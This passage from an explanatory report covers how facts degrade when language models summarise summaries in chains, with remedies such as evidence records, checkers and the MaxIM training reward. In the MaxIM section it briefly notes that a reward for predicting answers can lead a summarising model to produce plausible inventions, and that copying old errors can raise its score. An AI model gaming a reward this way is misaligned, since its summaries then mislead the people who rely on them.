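Another option is to copy important wording. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared pairs of chained summaries that preserved the facts about equally well but kept different numbers of the original key phrases. They measured how much the next worker lost from each. The two kinds did about equally well in the early steps, but the summaries with more original phrases lost less in the later ones. Key phrases are only a rough sign of copying, and workers chose their own wording, so something else about those summaries may have helped.

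Copied sentences take up more space and can mislead when they lose their context. Tamblyn's fictional paper on naps ends with "Naps may help in this group." If a report copied that sentence after a paragraph about truck drivers, every word would be accurate, but readers would think she had studied truck drivers.

### Keeping the evidence with the claim

A pipeline can pass on a short record with each claim, so that later steps still have the details a summary tends to drop. For the nap study, the record might look like this:

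| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Night-shift nurses who napped before driving home reported fewer drowsy moments at the wheel. |
| Certainty | "may help" |
| Who was studied | 84 nurses at one hospital, over 12 weeks |
| Quotation | "reported 18% fewer drowsy moments at the wheel" |
| Source | A link to the sentence in Tamblyn's paper |

An empty "certainty" field is easier to notice than a missing "may" in a paragraph. This claim rests on reasoning, but *Faithful, Not Corrective* provides some evidence that fixed fields help. It tested a format with six of them, including people, quantities and prohibitions. The weak model had trouble filling them in and got only 80% of the facts right after the first step, compared with 96% for prose with the precise instruction. Over the next five steps, however, the fixed fields lost about 5 percentage points and the prose lost 14, which cut the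 prose's lead from 16 points to 6.

A format in which the model invented its own field names lost 14 points over the same steps. Fixed names may help by giving each fact a regular place, or the model may just have seen more text in the fixed format during training. With the strong model, the format made almost no difference.

Fields preserve errors as well as facts, and they kept nearly all the false names that the researcher planted. These errors didn't spread to the neighboring facts, but the right name couldn't be recovered from the rest of the message. Kwon's test of notes showed that a record is safer when it includes the numbers behind a total.

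Software can also copy a finished record so that no model has to rewrite it. *ConCise* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer a question through several rounds of searching. After each round, the model writes a short conclusion, and the software adds it to a list and discards the documents. Earlier conclusions never change, whereas a summary that the model rewrites after every round can keep losing early facts.

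Yan and colleagues compared this method with agents that kept all their documents, using three models, two sets of questions and two search methods. By the fourth round, the input was 65% shorter on average. Accuracy rose in five of the 12 comparisons and fell or stayed the same in seven. It rose by about 8 points on average with a simple search method and fell by about 1 with an agent trained to search. They did not include an agent that rewrites its summary, so the experiment does not test their main argument for the list.

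The list can also lock in a bad conclusion. One question was which of two films had the director who died first. The agent first concluded that it "cannot determine which died first", wrote much the same in the next two rounds, and then answered wrongly. The agent that kept its documents answered correctly. Yan and colleagues suggest keeping the documents from the last two rounds or holding back uncertain conclusions, but they did not test either idea.

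Links add little length, but the Pew study found that people rarely open them. A program can open every link and check that the quoted words appear there exactly. This would catch the altered quotation from the union leader, but it would not show whether a genuine quotation supports the claim.

Citations written by the model are less dependable. When Ou and Lapata had the model cite source passages in its summaries but did not show it those passages during merging, 60.0% of the claims about the novel were correct, compared with 59.1% without citations. Choosing passages by the model's citations was also the least effective of their three methods.

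### Checking between steps

A checker should compare each new version with the original, not just with the previous version. Majumdar proves that such checks slow the growth of errors within a single long output. An early mistake makes later ones more likely because the model builds on the text that contains it. If a checker finds the mistake and restores the correct text, this extra risk drops to zero, then grows only until the next check.

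The proof assumes a checker that never makes the text worse, and it applies to a chain of summaries only by analogy. Majumdar also explains why some errors are easier to check than others. A program can find a missing bracket in computer code by looking at the nearby text, but nobody can judge from one line whether a poem is coherent. In a summary, a checker can compare a number with one passage of the source, but it needs the whole source to detect that the summary omits the main objection to a plan.

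A checker is much less useful if it has the same blind spots as the writer. Suppose each step adds one error, and a checker runs every five steps, removing 80% of the errors the first time. Without checks, the text would have 20 errors after 20 steps. If the checker's misses are random, about one remains, because each check has another chance to catch what the last one missed. If it always misses the same kind of error, which makes up 20% of all errors added, four remain after 20 steps and 20 after 100. A trial of a single check would show an 80% success rate in both cases.

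Using a different model or a person as the checker may reduce this overlap. Automatic scores can also favor a less accurate summary. On Ou and Lapata's book summaries, two measures of agreement with the source gave higher average scores to summaries made from extracted passages alone than to those made from the passages and intermediate summaries together. But in the hand check of one novel, the summary made from passages alone had the smallest share of correct claims.

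Checking a summary against the original means reading the original, so a full check can take about as much work as writing a new summary. If the original is short enough, writing a new one is often simpler. Checks are more useful when people have edited the document, because a new summary would discard their edits. Human checks of long texts are expensive. Ou and Lapata cite an earlier study in which checking the summaries of one book took ten hours and cost $200 to $250, not counting the time to read the book.

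### Training a model to keep running summaries

Developers can also train a model for repeated summarizing. *MaxIM* does this for a running summary, which the model updates whenever new text arrives. One reward measures how well the summary predicts the answers to later questions. As explained earlier, that reward alone can encourage plausible inventions, so the researchers added a consistency term:

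r = (1/|z|) Σ<sub>i</sub> [log q(z<sub>i</sub> | z<sub><i</sub>, h) − log q(z<sub>i</sub> | z<sub><i</sub>)]

Here z is the new summary, |z| is its length in tokens, and h is the previous summary together with the new text. A second model, the critic, estimates the probability q of each token with and without h. If h raises the probability of a name from 0.001 to 0.5, that token adds log 500, or about 6.2. A word like "exhausted" adds nothing if it is equally likely with or without h.

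To test the method, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read scientific papers in up to 25 pieces while keeping a summary of at most 500 tokens. The model then answered multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. It gained one point for a correct answer, gained none for "insufficient information", and lost a third of a point for a wrong answer. A separate test covered details from early in the paper.

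| Summarizer | Score | Score on early details |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| Trained only on task results | 54.4% | 32.2% |
| *MaxIM* without the consistency term | 51.5% | – |
| *MaxIM* | 66.4% | 48.6% |

The consistency term therefore added about 15 points, but this result depended on when during training the researchers phased out the two extra rewards. With other schedules, *MaxIM* scored between 57% and 61%.

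In summaries of conversations, the share of claims that contradicted the source fell from 11.0% with instructions alone to 4.3% with *MaxIM*, but in summaries of papers it rose from 0.5% to 1.1%.

The term also has a weakness in long chains. Because h includes the previous summary, copying an old error from it raises the score just as copying a fact does. The reward for predicting correct answers may discourage some of these errors, but only those that affect answers to the training questions.

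Training required more than 1,800 papers, synthetic questions and summaries, and many practice runs, although the finished summarizer doesn't need the critic. Allowing a longer summary may take less work than training. The untrained model, given only instructions and a limit of 2,000 tokens, scored 64.3%, almost as much as the trained model with a limit of 500.

### A procedure for designing a pipeline

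The table puts these remedies in the order in which someone building a pipeline could apply them.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the original, and attach a link to it to every later version. | Reasoning: a later step cannot restore a lost detail without an outside source. |
| 2. Write each summary from the original if the model can handle its length. | Experiments with human writers and game-playing agents |
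| 3. If the original is too long, merge partial summaries with source passages beside them. | Experiment by Ou and Lapata, with modest average gains |
| 4. If a chain is unavoidable, measure how many facts survive each step and use s<sup>r</sup> to decide how often to return to the original. | Reasoning: the formula assumes a constant rate of loss. |
| 5. Tell the model exactly what to preserve, and use a low temperature. | Experiments on translation and work briefs, mostly with small models |
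| 6. Put hedges, samples and quotations in fixed fields, and let software copy them. | Experiment for fixed fields with a weak model; reasoning for hedges and software copying |
| 7. Before anyone acts on the text, have a person or a different model compare it with the original. | Reasoning |
| 8. Test the whole pipeline on documents with known facts, next to direct summaries of the same length. | Experimental method of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues |
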